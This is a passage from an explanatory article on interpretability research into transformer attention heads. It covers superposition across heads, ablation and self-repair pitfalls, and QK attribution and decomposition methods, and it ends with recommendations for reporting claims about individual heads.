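| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
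|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concluded that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads. However, the counts are not directly comparable. Disabling one key-value head affects all the query heads that share it, which means six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. For names and facts, the critical head in both of these models is in the very first layer. Damage there can spoil everything that later layers compute, so it doesn't show that the head itself performs the task. (For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives the number of heads needed to disrupt factual recall as one in some places and eight in another.)

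The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models. Even a comparison of matched models would measure whole tasks, which can involve many features and several layers, and it wouldn't show whether Pythia's extra heads are backups. Grouped-query attention also doesn't reduce the number of attention patterns, because each query head still has its own.

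### Are there more features than heads?

The dictionaries in these studies contain far more features than the layers have heads, but researchers choose each dictionary's size in advance. The features are also narrow. In the two-layer model with the "Which" feature, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that depended mainly on one induction head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for predicting a particular repeated token. One could count these as one feature or as hundreds, as with any head that copies many words.

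Lorsa has the same problem. Each of its heads writes in only one direction, so reproducing everything a 64-dimensional head can write takes at least 64 Lorsa heads. A layer with 12 such heads could therefore require 768 Lorsa heads even if each original head had only one function. He et al. also report that most of their trained Lorsa heads are inactive, which makes 6,000 an even poorer estimate of the number of features.

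Jermyn and colleagues tried to get around this by grouping MTC features with similar head loadings. Features in the same group have nearly the same attention pattern and differ only in what they move. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, regardless of how many groups they requested. That is compatible with the layer using more distinct mixtures of heads than it has heads, as superposition requires. But the method always returns the requested number of groups, so it can't establish how many features the layer has.

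The number of rules is known in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* because the researchers designed the task. They trained a two-layer transformer on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters with their labels, followed by a third character whose label the model must predict. The characters come from 12,800 classes, but the final layer has only eight heads, with eight dimensions each. By the end of training, these heads implement skip-trigrams of the form "if this label appeared earlier and the current character belongs to its class, predict the label". The rules are sparse because each sequence involves only two labels.

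These heads put an average weight of only about 0.8 on the correct label. To find out why, the researchers sharpened the attention of individual heads. This made a head more accurate when it worked alone, but often made the whole network less accurate when all eight heads were active. The imprecise weights seem to be adjusted to one another, as one would expect if the heads share many features and have to limit the interference between them.

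If every rule counts as a feature, this model meets the test of having more sparse features than heads. But the heads may instead perform one general operation, "attend to the label that matches the character", with the 12,800 pairs stored in their weights. Eight dimensions are very few for that many pairs, so the imprecision could come from the width of the heads rather than their number. The researchers call their interpretation "somewhat speculative", and the result comes from a small network that was not trained on language.

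## What can still be learned from a single head?

Researchers often name a head after what it does on one task, then test the name by switching the head off (ablation). If the model then fails at the task, the name seems right. But this test can mislead, and Anthropic's May 2023 note warned against studying heads one at a time.

Suppose that heads A and B each add 3 to the score of "mind" after "Keep it in", and that nothing else affects this score. If the strongest rival word scores 4, the model predicts "mind" by 6 to 4. Without head A, the rival wins by 4 to 3, so a researcher might call A the "keep in mind" head, although B contributes just as much. If the rival scores only 2, "mind" still wins without A, by 3 to 2, and the researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant. Head A contributes 3 in both cases. It might also match closing brackets with opening ones in computer code, which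 a test on English idioms would not reveal.

### One head with three jobs

HeadVis helps find such unseen jobs by showing where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One of the model's early heads was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to a previous one. In ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It frequently does the same with long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

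These could still be one behaviour if the head processed all three kinds of token alike. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot, and together they covered most of the examples the researchers examined. The researchers also found a limit that the earlier examples had not suggested. When they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

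This head supports only one half of the superposition hypothesis, since a single head is wide enough to do several jobs. Luger and colleagues suspect that some features are spread across several heads, but in May 2026 they had no confirmed example from a real language model. The line-width heads work together, but each can be understood on its own.

They propose a more direct test for heads with several behaviours, which is to find weights for three new heads that each perform one of the behaviours and check that the three together reproduce the original head. Success would show that the behaviours are separable, but each new head could still be only part of a feature that is spread across several heads.

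### Why a head attends where it does

Induction heads are the clearest examples of heads with one recognisable job, but even they vary in what they match. In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". In one poem, a middle-layer induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", but the attention pattern doesn't show why.

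Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to find out, called QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. At the current position, feature i has activation aᵢ and direction uᵢ. At the attended position, feature j has activation bⱼ and direction vⱼ. If M is the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, the attention score before the softmax is

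score = (Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ)ᵀ M (Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ M vⱼ)

plus some terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs by size. In the poem, the top pair was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was matching rhymes. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

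A single attention score can also combine several comparisons. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong pairs of features between the second "Mary" and "Sue", and only weak contributions when they matched a feature from one pair with a feature from the other. The terms might look like this, with invented numbers:

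| Feature at the second "Mary" | "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The score is 5.3, and nearly all of it comes from the diagonal terms. If the head made only one comparison, such as whether both tokens are names, each term would be the product of a row number and a column number. The two off-diagonal terms would then have the same product as the two diagonal terms, but their product is 0.02 and the diagonal product is 6. The head therefore makes at least two comparisons, and a label like "induction head" covers only one of them.

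QK attributions explain scores, not attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from the scores of all positions, so a head may attend to "Sue" partly because the other positions have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Some heads nevertheless look like useful units for more than one task. When Haiku answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does if they don't. The researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of one such head could also reverse the answer. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so their function seems to be more general than checking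 colours.

### Heads that resist a short description

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the option with an active "correct answer" feature. Luger and colleagues later examined one of these "answer selection" heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It was active on a function that classified sentiment and on a dialogue between two speakers. In the plots, it formed one continuous cloud, while the line-width head formed separate clusters.

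QK attributions suggested a common pattern in which the model marks some content as relevant, and the head attends to it when the model is about to produce matching content. Different features mark the content in different texts. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a "year" feature were all about years.

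The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single general job, but they are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Relevant content" is so broad that it could cover several jobs.

A third head, in a middle layer, mostly attends between places, people and teams. To find its rule, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head does this by suppressing attention from a country to its own cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's weights turn this into a similarity of −0.47 between the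 country's query and its cities' keys, while the similarity for foreign cities stays near zero.

This result is precise for an artificial kind of sentence, but it explains ordinary text less well. Some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the difference in country doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

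### When later heads compensate

Ablation has a further problem, because the rest of the model can react to it. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues selected the heads that contributed most to the connection between the second "Aunt" and "Sally". They weakened the features at "Sally" that mark the name of an aunt or uncle, but only inside the QK circuits of these heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead, but they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

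When a head is ablated, later heads may compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one layer of heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports tests of every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers, though ablating them still had a small but noticeable effect.

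Compensation can look like a feature spread across heads. Suppose head A copies "Sally" by itself, and a later head B attends to "Sally" only if A doesn't copy it. A researcher has to disable both heads to change the prediction, and may conclude that the feature is spread across them. But B contributes nothing when the model runs normally, whereas a spread feature needs both heads at once. If the researcher freezes B's attention pattern from the normal run, disabling A is enough to change the prediction.

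According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), apparent compensation often involves no backup. Suppose head A raises the right answer's score by 5, a later component always cancels 40% of A's contribution, and the rest of the model adds 4. The total is 4 + 5 − 2 = 7. Removing A leaves nothing to cancel, so the total drops to 4. The drop is 3 rather than 5, which looks as if another component made up the other 2, although none has taken on a new role.

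To separate these explanations, Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed an important signal in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing new until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal throughout. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, mainly by intervening on single neurons. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. The researchers chose components that write words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions are not typical of whole models. Their evidence on heads comes from GPT-2 Small, which had to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

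Either backup heads or counterweights could explain the "Aunt Sally" result, since freezing attention patterns stops both from changing where they attend. The heads that still had to be changed might share a feature, duplicate each other, or handle different parts of the task.

### Explaining attention without knowing the features

Replacement layers don't fully explain why a head attends where it does. Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given, and researchers still have to interpret Lorsa's QK circuits. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the interesting part is where the head attends.

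In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn and colleagues tried to break this choice into simple parts with a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's queries into a list of features, and another does the same for its keys. Query feature 1 can interact only with key feature 1, and so on down the lists. The method adds up the scores from these pairs and applies a softmax. Training makes the result resemble the original attention pattern.

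In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention patterns, however many features the researchers allowed. Some were specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that begin with C or K. When the researchers trained on all the heads of a layer together, the remaining features tended to cancel out, half raising attention scores and half lowering them. The method also struggled to match the original patterns with few active features. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that one number per query feature and one per key feature were too few, and turned to features with several dimensions. The method may have missed behavior that needs more than one number per feature, so this result doesn't show that heads do little besides induction.

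Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that they already know. Suppose a prompt lists various items and then asks for the fruits. For each query q and key k, the researchers multiply every coordinate of q by every coordinate of k, which gives a table of numbers. They average these tables over the items that are fruits, average them again over the items that aren't, and subtract:

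ΔC = average(q kᵀ for fruits) − average(q kᵀ for other items)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then shows how many dimensions the head uses to match "fruit" and which directions they lie in.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the heads that pick items from lists needed only one dimension for each of five categories. Swapping these five dimensions between the keys of two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. In a second task, the model had to recall which box held an object such as the jam. Some heads used two or three dimensions to match the object's place in the list and nine or ten to match its identity. Swapping both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention to another box. Part of the attention scores remained unexplained, so these heads also respond to something else.

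Lee and colleagues also trained single heads on artificial data whose features they knew. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as all the features fitted into the head. When they didn't, the head mixed them, and the method became unreliable. This mixing is superposition inside one head's QK circuit, and it can occur even if no feature extends to a second head. The method also requires researchers to know what to look for, so it can't reveal a job that nobody has thought of. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead search for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head's attention on a given prompt. They report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads", which is another reason to study more than one head.

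### What to report about a head

"This head selects the correct answer" is convenient as a name, but too loose to report as a finding. A more careful version would be: "On these multiple-choice questions, the head attends to the option with an active 'correct answer' feature and copies its label. In a random sample of its strongest activity on ordinary text, this description fits N out of 100 cases." The sample should include cases that don't fit, and the researcher should vary the input to look for limits like the one at 1986. Kamath and colleagues name heads only for their role on the prompt being studied, and don't generally expect them to have the same single role elsewhere.

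A claim based on ablating a head should state what replaced the head's output and whether later heads could change in response. Ideally, it also reports the head's direct contribution alongside the total change, since a large gap between them suggests that other parts of the model compensate for the head's removal or normally counteract its output. The researcher should also list the other heads that carry the same information and test them separately and together. These tests don't require a position on attention superposition, and their results remain useful if the head later turns out to hold only part of a feature.

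Such limited claims may become more common, because Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has the main goal of fully breaking neural networks down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced a focus on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete list of attentional features would serve the older goal. The newer work includes investigations of unwanted behaviour, which Lindsey says often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Such an investigation may only need to establish what a few heads did in one transcript, even if their other functions remain unknown.
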